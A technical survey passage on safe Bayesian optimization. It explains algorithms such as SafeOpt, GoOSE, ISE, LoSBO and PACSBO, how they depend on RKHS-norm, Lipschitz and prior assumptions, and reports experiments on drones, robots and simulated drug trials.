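Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to apply the method to a real robot. They tuned two gains of the controller that moves a small four-rotor drone horizontally. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre, and they scored its performance over five seconds on position error, movements and control effort.

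The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that would certainly cause a crash. It started with a pair that gave poor but stable flight. The safety threshold was slightly below this pair's performance. If the two had been equal, the algorithm would have had no slack with which to certify any neighbouring pair as safe.

After 30 trials, the algorithm had found gains that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. Its first trials were close to the starting point, later ones spread out across the safe region, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. A standard Bayesian optimization algorithm would have started with the pair of gains it was most uncertain about, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

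This version of SafeOpt certifies a setting if the GP's lower bound there is above the threshold, so it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, which is hard to determine for a real robot. In the numerical example with β = 2, this rule certifies settings up to a distance of about 2.5, compared with 2 under the Lipschitz rule. To decide whether a safe setting is a potential expander, the algorithm adds an imaginary measurement there, equal to the setting's upper bound, and checks whether any new setting would become safe.

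### Several constraints

Even a valid guarantee covers only the quantity that the designer chose to constrain, so a limit on performance alone may not keep a system safe. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a more complex controller for the same drone, at first constraining only performance. The performance measure rewarded fast changes of position, so the algorithm chose increasingly aggressive controllers. These amplified the noise in the sensor readings, and the drone crashed.

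The SafeOpt-MC algorithm models the reward and each safety quantity separately. It measures all of them in each trial and certifies a setting as safe only if the setting passes every safety check. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it next tries the one with the widest confidence interval for any of these quantities. When it tuned a drone's controller with an added limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rate of rotation, it stopped expanding the safe set before reaching the dangerous controllers. It found a better controller by increasing the damping instead.

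In a further experiment, the drone had to fly a circle of one-metre radius, with limits on both its tracking error and its rate of rotation. Berkenkamp and colleagues began at one metre per second and used the GP to apply what the algorithm had learned there to higher speeds. At each step, they chose the highest speed at which at least one controller could be certified as safe using the model. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second within the limits, and the best controller at that speed was less aggressive than the best one at one metre per second.

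Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety and convergence for the version that uses a Lipschitz constant. They prove only safety for the version they used on the drone, which relies on the GP's own bounds. Proving that this version explores the whole reachable set is hard because the settings it can certify depend on the data in a more complicated way. The drone experiments also used a constant β of 2, which roughly limits the failure probability of each trial rather than of the whole run.

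### Exploring only where it helps

SafeOpt may spend many trials on settings that cannot be optimal, because it tries to learn the whole reachable set. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first expands the safe set as far as possible and then searches within it for the best setting, as Bottero, Luis and colleagues explain in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*. But StageOpt still explores regions that are irrelevant to the optimum.

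Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, instead let the search for the optimum determine which settings need a safety check. Their algorithm, GoOSE, is an add-on to an ordinary optimization algorithm that ignores safety. It maintains a pessimistic set of certified settings and an optimistic set of settings that might still turn out to be safe. The ordinary algorithm proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the setting is already certified, the learner tries it. Otherwise GoOSE measures certified settings that could help certify the proposal, until it can certify it or rule it out. If GoOSE rules it out, it asks for another proposal.

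Suppose the learner has found a setting with a reward of 2, and no setting beyond the left edge of the safe set can have a reward above 1. SafeOpt may still measure the left edge, because this could enlarge the safe set. With GoOSE, a sensible optimization algorithm never proposes a setting beyond that edge, so the learner uses no trials to expand the safe set in that direction.

GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on its number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's time bound, so its worst case is no better than SafeOpt's, but GoOSE only needs that many measurements if the ordinary algorithm's proposals require them. Apart from these measurements, GoOSE keeps that algorithm's guarantees within the region it can certify as safe.

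Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables. It approached the best reachable setting faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially with two variables, where the safe region has a longer edge to explore. They also simulated a rover that had to find a safe path between two points on real maps of Mars. Over 64 scenarios, GoOSE found a first path with 30% as many measurements as an earlier method that explored without a goal.

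### Measuring what is most informative

A wide confidence interval is only an indirect sign that a measurement will help to enlarge the safe set. Bottero and colleagues instead calculate how much a measurement at a safe setting x is likely to reveal about whether another setting z is safe. They use entropy to measure the uncertainty about whether z is safe. The entropy is 0.69 if z has a 50% probability of being safe and 0.06 if the probability is 99%. Their algorithm, ISE, finds the pair of x and z for which measuring at x gives the largest expected reduction in this entropy, then measures at that x.

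ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a finite grid of settings. Grids become impractical with several variables, since ten values for each of five variables give 100,000 combinations. ISE also accounts for differences in noise. If measurements are much noisier in one part of the safe region, SafeOpt may keep returning there because the intervals stay wide, while ISE can choose a setting where each measurement provides more information.

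Bottero and colleagues tested ISE on 100 random functions of two variables, with 100 measurements each. It enlarged the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any Lipschitz constant they tried. StageOpt used the constant only to identify potential expanders in this comparison. It sometimes found none when the constant was too high, and it wasted measurements far from the edge when the constant was too low, because almost every setting then looked like an expander. All the algorithms had similar rates of safety violations. ISE also performed well with five variables, and a version that searches along one random line at a time outperformed StageOpt-like methods with nine and ten variables when the noise was uneven.

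The original theorem for ISE shows that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty within it eventually falls below any chosen level. This is weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee of finding nearly the best reachable setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of guarantee, defining the reachable set with the GP instead of a Lipschitz constant. Its extended algorithm also calculates how much each measurement would reveal about the best achievable reward, then makes the measurement that is most informative about either safety or that reward.

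### Keeping total losses low

SafeOpt's theorem covers the quality of the setting it eventually recommends, but not the reward lost during the search, which can be large. If the best setting gives a reward of 5 and settings at the edge of the safe region give almost no reward, 100 measurements at the edge lose about 500 in total reward. In a clinical trial, that would mean giving 100 participants a poor treatment so that others could benefit later.

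Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, show how to limit the total loss when safety is monotonic in one variable. Their main example is a drug whose toxicity rises with its dose, though its benefit may not. Both can also depend on other variables, such as the dose of a second drug. Losalka and Scarlett assume that a dose of zero is safe whatever the values of these other variables.

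For each value of the other variables, the safe doses then form a single range that starts at zero, so the learner can reach every safe dose from below without crossing unsafe ones, to within the accuracy of its measurements. Losalka and Scarlett can therefore measure regret against the best safe choice overall instead of the best reachable one.

Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, stops considering a value of the other variables once even its best plausible safe dose would be worse than an option the learner already knows. It also tests higher doses only where they could improve on the best known result. Over T rounds, its regret is at most of order

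(1 + F/G)(β₁√(Tγ₁) + β₂√(Tγ₂))

where β₁ and γ₁ belong to the model of benefit, and β₂ and γ₂ to the model of toxicity. F is the fastest rate at which benefit can rise with dose, and G is the slowest rate at which toxicity can rise. For the squared exponential kernel, this bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

Multiplying the uncertainty about toxicity by F/G gives the most benefit the learner could lose. Suppose toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose and benefit by at most 2. If the learner is uncertain about toxicity by 0.1, it may have to stay up to 0.2 units below the highest safe dose, losing at most 0.4 in benefit. If toxicity rose by as little as 0.01 per unit, the same uncertainty could keep the learner 10 units below the highest safe dose, for a loss of up to 20 in benefit. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some limits on these two rates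 are unavoidable in general.

In a simulated trial of two drugs, toxicity rose with both doses, but the benefit peaked at intermediate ones. M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe combination, and its average loss per round kept falling as its choices concentrated near the best doses. SafeOpt-MC kept testing combinations near the safety limit long after it had found better ones.

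## What happens when the assumed smoothness is wrong or unknown?

SafeOpt's guarantees assume that β is large enough for the confidence bounds μ(x) ± βs(x) to be valid. To calculate such a β, the learner needs an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is. The learner may certify unsafe settings if this limit is too low, and may never leave its starting point if it is too high. No general method finds a suitable limit for an unknown function, so researchers have looked for other assumptions to replace it.

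### The RKHS norm

The RKHS of a kernel k contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel, with centres at different settings, and the limits of such sums. If f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + ... + αₙk(x, xₙ), its norm is

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ))

A single copy of the squared exponential kernel with weight 1 is a smooth bump with height 1 and norm 1. A function that changes more abruptly needs large weights of opposite sign, which raise the norm. If a function is 1 at one setting and −1 at another, its norm is at least 1.4 when the settings are far apart, 2.3 when they are one length-scale apart, and 20 when they are a tenth of a length-scale apart.

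The norm also depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norms of several simple functions under three kernels of different smoothness from the common Matérn family. For sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, the norm is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. A function with a kink, such as |x|, has a finite norm under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

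An engineer may know a machine well and still not know its RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of this norm and found that, except in trivial cases, none of them turns realistic practical knowledge into a numerical upper bound.

### From the norm to β

Most analyses of SafeOpt and its variants use this formula:

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is the assumed upper limit on the norm, γ is the maximum information gain from the measurements so far, and δ is the failure probability. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

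With R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the second term of β is 0.56. The total is about 10.6 for B = 10 and about 3.1 for B = 2.5, so most of β comes from the assumed norm B.

This version of the formula applies if the noise variance in the GP model is at least 1. A variant for smaller variances divides R by the square root of the variance and replaces γ with a quantity calculated from the settings the learner has measured. If the variance is 0.01 and the measurements carry 10 units of information, the second term rises to 5.4, so β is 15.4 when B = 10.

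In practice, most users choose a much smaller β. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fix it at 2, 3 or 4. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) suggest that this is because the oldest valid formula has very large constants and its successor contains γ, which is hard to evaluate. Computable versions now exist, but most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

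A β of 2 gives about 95% confidence only for a single setting at a single time, and only if the true function is a random draw from the GP. That figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

### How often a fixed β fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 data sets for each function. Each data set contained noisy measurements at 100 random settings. The GP had the correct kernel and noise level. With β = 2, the bounds did not contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

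The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average. The bounds must therefore have failed for most data sets on some functions and for very few on others. A user with a single unknown function cannot tell which of these groups it belongs to.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. They used a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true value, and the calculated bounds had a failure probability of 1%. In the table, performance is the recommended setting's margin above the safety threshold, divided by the largest margin of any setting.

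| Bounds | Runs with a violation, average function | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Calculated with B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Calculated with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Calculated with B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

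SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. With calculated bounds, it broke the constraint in 1,338 runs when the norm was understated as B = 2.5 and in none when the norm was correct. These rates are not typical, because Fiedler and colleagues selected the function for its many violations. They are still the right test of the guarantee, which limits the failure probability to 1% for every function with the stated norm. With B = 2.5, the average rate is below 1%, but the rate on the worst function is 13 times that limit.

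In the first experiment, the constraint was violated less often than the bounds failed, partly because a failure of the bounds is often harmless. For example, the true value may be higher than the upper bound, or the true value and the bound may both be far above the threshold.

The valid bounds were safe, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring even with the correct norm. Doubling the norm raised this to more than two thirds.

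### Why measurements cannot settle the norm

Suppose the learner has measured two settings one length-scale apart, and both have a value of exactly 1. Under the squared exponential kernel, the lowest-norm function that fits these measurements is nearly flat between them and has a norm of 1.1. But the true function could fit the same measurements and dip narrowly to −1 halfway between them, in which case its norm would be at least 12.1.

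If the safety threshold is 0, the setting in the middle of the dip is unsafe. A learner that assumes B = 2 calculates a lower bound of 0.81 there, so it certifies the setting as safe and violates the constraint when it tries the setting. With B = 12.1, the lower bound is −1, so the learner does not try it.

More measurements would rule out this dip, but a narrower one with an even higher norm would still be possible. Exact measurements at a finite number of settings therefore give only a lower limit on the norm. As Wenzel and colleagues explain, this limit is the norm of the lowest-norm function that passes through all the measured values. A safe learner also has fewer measurements, because it cannot test settings it has not certified.

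Guessing a very high norm can stop the learner completely. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with a length-scale of 4, the threshold is 0, only whole-number settings are available, and the learner knows that the value at setting 0 is exactly 1.5. At setting 1, the GP predicts a mean of 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The version of SafeOpt that relies on the GP's own bounds certifies setting 1 only if β is below 5.9. With a β of 10.6, the lower bound at setting 1 is −1.15, and more measurements at setting 0 can't change it, so the learner never leaves setting 0. The version with a Lipschitz constant can still advance after enough repeated measurements, but these may use up a small budget of experiments.

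An incorrect kernel makes choosing B even harder. If the assumed length-scale is too long, the true function may have no finite norm under the kernel, in which case no value of B is valid. Stenger and colleagues cite an application in which incorrect GP parameters led to safety violations. Many users therefore fix these parameters before the search, but it is not always clear how to choose them when the function is unknown.

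### A Lipschitz constant instead of a norm

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can judge. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), uses a Lipschitz constant L and an upper limit E on the size of the noise. SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but combines it with the GP's lower bound. LoSBO uses the measurement itself. After it measures a value y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

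y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. With y = 1.6, E = 0.1, L = 0.5 and h = 0, this certifies every setting within a distance of 3.

The noise is at most E, so the true value at x is at least y − E. The function can fall by at most Ld over the distance d, so the value at x′ is at least y − E − Ld, which is at least h. Since the initial safe set contains only safe settings, every setting LoSBO tries is certain to be safe if both assumptions are true.

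The GP is now used only to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor kernel or a β that is too small can slow the search but cannot cause a violation, so the user can adjust both during the run. In the experiments with 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, and reached a performance of 90.90%, higher than any version of SafeOpt in the table. However, LoSBO was given a nearly exact Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues obtained by evaluating each test function on a fine grid. A real user cannot do this safely, and a constant twice as large would halve the distance over which each measurement can certify safety.

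If measurement errors can be as large as 0.1, setting the noise limit E to 0.1 is enough for safety. But a safe setting right at the threshold may then give a measurement below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest E = 0.2 in this case, which keeps newly certified settings at least 0.1 above the threshold.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If its standard deviation is 0.1 and the user sets E = 0.3, the chance that at least one of 100 measurements exceeds the true value by more than 0.3 is about 13%. With E = 0.5, the chance falls to about 1 in 35,000, but each measurement certifies fewer settings.

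LoSBO has no proof that it explores everything it could safely reach. In SafeOpt's proof, narrower confidence intervals eventually enlarge the safe set, but LoSBO's safe set doesn't depend on the intervals. Suppose a safe setting has a true value of 1, Ld = 0.95 for a neighbour, and the threshold is 0. SafeOpt can average repeated measurements until it knows the value to within 0.05, and then certify the neighbour. If the noise is at most 0.1 and E = 0.2, LoSBO can't certify the neighbour from this setting, because its highest possible measurement is 1.1, and 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.95 is negative. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments.

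Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of settings. Fiedler and colleagues also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a version that doesn't need a grid, and ran it on test functions with up to ten variables.

### Are Lipschitz constants easier to know?

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are usually unknown too, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. The example with the dip supports them, because the two equal measurements suggest a slope of zero, but the true function falls by 2 over half a length-scale. As with the RKHS norm, data alone give only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and collecting more data on the real system already requires safe experiments.

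Fiedler and colleagues argue for the Lipschitz constant, L, because it has a direct practical meaning and control engineers have long used such limits. They suggest deriving it before the first experiment from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case. Stenger and colleagues make similar suggestions but add that finding a valid limit is not trivial. LoSBO is therefore an improvement where someone can justify a value for L, but otherwise L is a guess, as B was.

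A single constant for all settings can also be useless even if it is correct. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. Starting from 1, the distance after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. If the reward depends on the final distance, a Lipschitz constant that covers both settings has to be above 100 million, and hardly any measurement could then certify a new setting. The RKHS norm has the same problem, since the steepest part of the function often lies in the unsafe region.

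### Estimating the norm with random functions

Another approach still uses the norm but estimates it during the search. In *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), the learner generates many random functions that fit its measurements up to noise. It builds them from copies of the kernel with random centres and weights, so it can calculate their norms exactly. Its estimate of the true norm must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. For 1,000 random functions with norms between 0 and 20, a failure probability of 1% gives a margin of about 1.

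The margin covers only the error from using 1,000 functions instead of infinitely many. PACSBO also assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all such random functions. If the true function has a dip much rougher than the random functions, the estimate can be too low, no matter how many functions the learner generates.

The later algorithm by Tokmak and colleagues uses one of the highest norms among the random functions as its estimate. It assumes that, given the data, the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. With the values in their experiments, the learner generates 1,000 functions, discards the almost 80 with the highest norms, and uses the next highest norm. A neural network trained on artificial functions can raise this estimate, but the proof doesn't depend on the network.

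With at least 99% confidence, the random functions are representative enough for the guarantee to apply. If they are, the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. Allowing another 1% for misleading measurement noise leaves a probability of at least 89% that the whole run is safe, much lower than the 99% that Fiedler and colleagues aimed for.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has already tried, to reduce the effect of steep unsafe regions. A smooth region then has a low norm even if the function is very steep elsewhere. Each region has its own grid, which makes problems with more variables manageable.

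Tokmak and colleagues tested their norm estimates on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, and only two estimates were too low. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt explored too slowly to find the optimum when it assumed a norm of 25 and violated the constraint when it assumed 1, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. In simulated control tasks, SafeOpt with a low norm often violated the constraint, for example by crashing a lunar lander, while the new algorithm stayed safe. The new algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without any unsafe experiments.

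These results are encouraging, but the 200 test functions were random sums of kernels, so they resembled the functions the learner used for comparison. A real machine's behavior may not resemble these functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior over functions and that the method is essentially Bayesian.

### Estimating the norm from its rate of growth

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by extrapolation, without random functions. They measure the function on a series of increasingly dense grids and, for each grid, calculate the norm of the lowest-norm function that fits the data. These norms rise towards the true norm as the grids become denser, and for many kernels the rate of approach depends on the function's smoothness in a known way. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to these norms and extending it to a grid spacing of zero.

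Suppose the squared norms are 16, 18 and 19 on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. The increases are 2 and 1. If they continue to halve, the squared norm approaches 20, so the estimated norm is about 4.5.

A second version estimates an upper limit on the norm by adding up limits on all future increases. Wenzel and colleagues tested both versions on functions of one and two variables. In the 16 cases with a known finite norm, the second version's estimates were all within 0.6% of the true value. Fifteen were at least as high as the true value, and the other was too low by less than 0.0001.

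This accuracy required up to 513 measurements with one variable, and the tests with two variables used up to 6,561. The measurements must also be noise-free and safe to take across the whole grid. A learner that can take such measurements on the real system has little need for safe exploration. The method is better suited to other tasks, such as replacing a slow but known control program with a fast approximation. For a simulated chemical reactor, Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of such a program, fitted an approximation to 50 points, and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

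Even with perfect measurements, the estimate is not a strict guarantee. The theory describes how the norms behave as the grid spacing approaches zero, but the method has to stop at some finite spacing and could miss a dip narrower than that. Wenzel and colleagues describe the algorithms as heuristic to some extent for this reason. They also exclude the squared exponential kernel, for which the necessary theory doesn't exist yet.

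### Noise that doesn't fit the formula

Even if the norm is correct, the formula for β can also fail if its noise assumption is wrong. Radar sensors and network delays, for example, can produce extreme errors more often than sub-Gaussian noise allows, and the size of these errors may depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that the learner can draw random samples from the noise distribution, for example with a model of the sensor.

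At each iteration, their algorithm draws a number of samples and takes the largest absolute error as its limit on the noise in that measurement. If the noise may exceed this limit with a probability of at most 10%, and the limits are adequate at all iterations with 99.9% confidence, the first iteration needs 71 samples and the hundredth needs 158. The new β is

β = B + √(λ/η)·√(e₁² + ... + eₜ²)

where e₁ to eₜ are the noise limits so far, η is the noise variance in the GP model, and λ is a number below 1 that depends on the measured settings. If every limit is 0.1, η is 0.01 and λ is close to 1, the second term is about 5 after 25 measurements and 10 after 100. The usual formula grows more slowly because it takes into account that independent errors partly cancel out.

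This growth weakens the convergence result. SafeOpt's time bound is finite only if β²γ eventually grows more slowly than the number of measurements. If the noise limits don't shrink, β² alone grows about as fast as the number of measurements. Tokmak and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal reachable setting within a time given by a formula, but not that this time is finite in general.

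The safety theorem states that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 90%, but the sampling argument only limits the failure probability for each iteration. To keep the total over 100 iterations at 10%, the limit for each iteration would have to be 0.1%, which takes about 16,600 samples at the hundredth iteration. This is still practical if samples are quick to generate.

In one simulated example, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting. The standard bounds led to a violation, while the new algorithm stayed safe. But the standard bounds used R = 0.00001, although the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.11 at setting 0.5, so the example is stronger evidence of the danger of badly understating the noise than of the danger of heavy tails. With light-tailed noise of the expected size, the two methods performed similarly.

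The algorithm also tuned the controller of a simulated robot arm for 200 iterations without a violation. It still requires the RKHS norm. Tokmak and colleagues set B to 1 in all their experiments, including the robot arm experiment, where the true norm is unknown.

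## How far does a Bayesian guarantee depend on a correct prior?

A learner can start from a prior and aim for a Bayesian guarantee, instead of assuming a limit on the unknown function's norm or a Lipschitz constant. The guarantee holds on average over the environments the prior describes, so if the prior is wrong, the true failure rate can be much higher than the stated one.

### What an average allows

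Suppose a manufacturer uses a safe learning algorithm to tune 10,000 devices that all respond slightly differently. A frequentist guarantee with a failure probability of 1% limits the chance of a violation to 1% for each device, whereas a Bayesian guarantee of 1% limits only the average chance over the devices. Both allow an average of 100 failures each time the manufacturer tunes all the devices. If it tunes them all ten times, the same 100 devices may fail every time under the Bayesian guarantee, but under the frequentist guarantee each device's expected number of failures is at most 0.1.

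The difference hardly affects the manufacturer's repair budget, but it matters a great deal to a patient whose unusual anatomy puts them among the 100.

A frequentist guarantee implies the Bayesian one, because if the failure probability is at most 1% in every environment, its average over the prior is also at most 1%. Limiting the failure probability in every environment through a Bayesian guarantee requires a much stricter bound on the average. If the average is at most δ, the failure probability in an environment with prior probability p can still be as high as δ/p. With 10,000 equally likely devices, the average would have to be at most one in a million to limit every device to 1%.

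A Bayesian guarantee, which averages over the prior, coincides with a worst-case guarantee if failure is equally likely in every environment. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) describes a similar case, a linear bandit so symmetric that its average and worst-case regret are equal.

### The cost of a wrong prior

Let p(e) be the prior probability of environment e, q(e) its true probability, and r(e) the probability that the learner violates the constraint there. The Bayesian guarantee is that the sum of p(e)r(e) over all environments is at most δ. If no environment is more than M times as likely in reality as under the prior, then q(e) ≤ M·p(e), and the true failure probability is

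Σ q(e)r(e) ≤ M Σ p(e)r(e) ≤ Mδ

With M = 20, a failure probability of 1% can rise to 20%. Suppose the learner always fails on devices with a particular fault and never on others. The failure probability rises this much if the prior assumes that 1% of devices have the fault, but 20% do. Russo and Van Roy state the same inequality for Bayesian regret.

If the prior gives the true environment a probability of zero, no finite M exists and the guarantee puts no limit on the probability of failure. A partial omission weakens the guarantee less. If the prior leaves out a fault that 5% of devices have but describes the other 95% correctly, all of the faulty devices and 1% of the others may fail, or 5.95% in total.

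M can also be infinite when the prior only underestimates how much environments vary. Suppose a safety quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and a true standard deviation of 2, but the prior assumes a standard deviation of 1. Values more than 4 away from the mean occur about once in 22 cases, but under the prior, they would occur about once in 16,000. The ratio is about 720, and it grows without limit for more extreme values. If the prior overestimates the variation, the inequality can be far too pessimistic. For example, if the prior assumes twice the true standard deviation for each of ten independent quantities, M is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even though the learner is more cautious than necessary.

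More data often corrects a wrong prior, but only if the learner collects it. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example of a bandit in which some arms always have a success rate of 1/2, while riskier arms have a good chance of having a rate of 3/4. The wrong prior gives each risky arm only a 1/T² chance of that higher rate, where T is the number of rounds. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm that is best under that model, so with ten arms and 1,000 rounds it has at most a 1% chance of trying a risky arm. The learner's beliefs about those arms therefore stay wrong, and it loses a constant amount of reward per round no matter how long it runs. In safe exploration, too much optimism is worse than too much pessimism, because a learner that is wrongly confident that a setting is safe may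 discover the error only by violating the constraint.

### Why a GP draw has an infinite norm

A Gaussian process prior and a limit on the RKHS norm can look like two versions of one assumption, because they use the same kernel and the same prediction formulas. They describe different functions, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain. For a continuous kernel on a bounded range of settings, functions of both kinds have the form

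f(x) = w₁b₁(x) + w₂b₂(x) + w₃b₃(x) + ...

where the kernel determines the basis functions b₁, b₂ and so on. In many common examples, the later ones oscillate faster. The squared RKHS norm of f is w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + ..., so a function belongs to the RKHS only if this sum is finite. In a draw from the GP, the weights are independent standard normal numbers, whose squares average 1. The first 100 terms therefore contribute about 100 to the squared norm, the first 10,000 about 10,000, and the sum never settles.

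A GP draw thus has an infinite norm with probability 1, unless the kernel has only finitely many basis functions, as a linear kernel does. Karvonen (2026), in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, calls this a classical result. Under suitable conditions, the draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS that admits rougher functions. For this reason, Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two approaches.

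Safety guarantees that assume a bound B on a function's RKHS norm don't transfer to functions drawn from a GP prior, because no finite B covers the functions that the GP typically produces. Bayesian guarantees don't transfer in the other direction either. The whole RKHS has prior probability zero, so a Bayesian guarantee could hold even if the learner failed on every function in it.

On a finite grid of N settings, the norm is finite, but the smoothest function through the drawn values typically has a norm of about √N. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt with random GP functions on grids of 2,500 settings, where this norm would typically be about 50. A β based on the norm would have to be at least that large, and SafeOpt would then hardly explore.

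The standard deviation s(x) also means something different under each assumption. Under the GP prior, it describes the spread of the unknown value at x. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free measurements of an RKHS function with norm 1, s(x) is the largest error the prediction at x can have. If the norm is B, the error can therefore be as large as B·s(x), which is why β contains B. A Bayesian β comes from the tails of the normal distribution instead.

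### A safe bandit with a GP prior

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the reward function and the constraint function are both draws from GPs with known kernels. For N actions, round t and failure probability δ, the bounds use

β = √(2 ln(2Nt²π²/(6δ)))

A normal variable is more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2), which here equals 6δ/(2Nt²π²). Summing this bound over two functions, N actions and all rounds gives δ. With 100 actions and δ = 0.01, β rises from 4.6 in the first round to 6.8 in round 500. The formula contains no norm, but δ now also includes the probability of drawing an unfavourable function from the prior.

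β depends on δ only through a logarithm, so guarding against a moderately wrong prior increases β only slightly. Setting δ = 0.0005 allows for M = 20 and raises the first β from 4.6 to 5.2. This works only if M is finite and the user can bound it.

The algorithm, SGP-UCB, first tries random actions from the initial safe set. It then considers only actions whose lower confidence bound meets the constraint and picks the one with the highest upper bound on reward. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, its regret in a long enough run is at most a constant times the length of the first phase, plus a term of order √(Tγ ln T), where γ is the information gain. Regret is measured against the best action that satisfies the constraint by a chosen margin, even if that action lies in a separate safe region that SafeOpt could not reach.

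In return, Amani and colleagues' method needs a varied initial safe set. For a linear constraint on d features, d linearly independent safe actions are enough. For the squared exponential kernel, the number of safe actions required over T rounds grows as (d + ln(T/margin))^d. With two features, 500 rounds and a margin of 0.01, this is about 160, ignoring constant factors.

Amani and colleagues ran simulations with 100 actions, 500 rounds and at most 25 initial safe actions. SGP-UCB had lower average regret than StageOpt and SafeOpt-MC when it started with 21 to 25 safe actions, but it did poorly with ten or fewer. For this noise level and margin, the theorem would require a first phase of more than 70,000 rounds. The simulations instead ended that phase when the safe set stopped growing, or after 100 rounds at the latest, so they do not test the regret bound.

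### Wrong kernels and fitted length-scales

The kernel is part of the prior, and users often estimate its length-scale from data. Suppose the learner has a noise-free measurement of 1.5 at setting 0, and values below 0 are unsafe. The true function is a draw from a GP with a length-scale of 4, but the learner has estimated a length-scale of 8. For a setting at a distance of 4, it predicts a mean of 1.32 with a standard deviation of 0.47. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.38, so the learner certifies the setting as safe. Under the estimated length-scale, the chance that the setting is unsafe is about 1 in 400. Under the correct length-scale, the mean is 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.80, and the chance is about 1 in 8.

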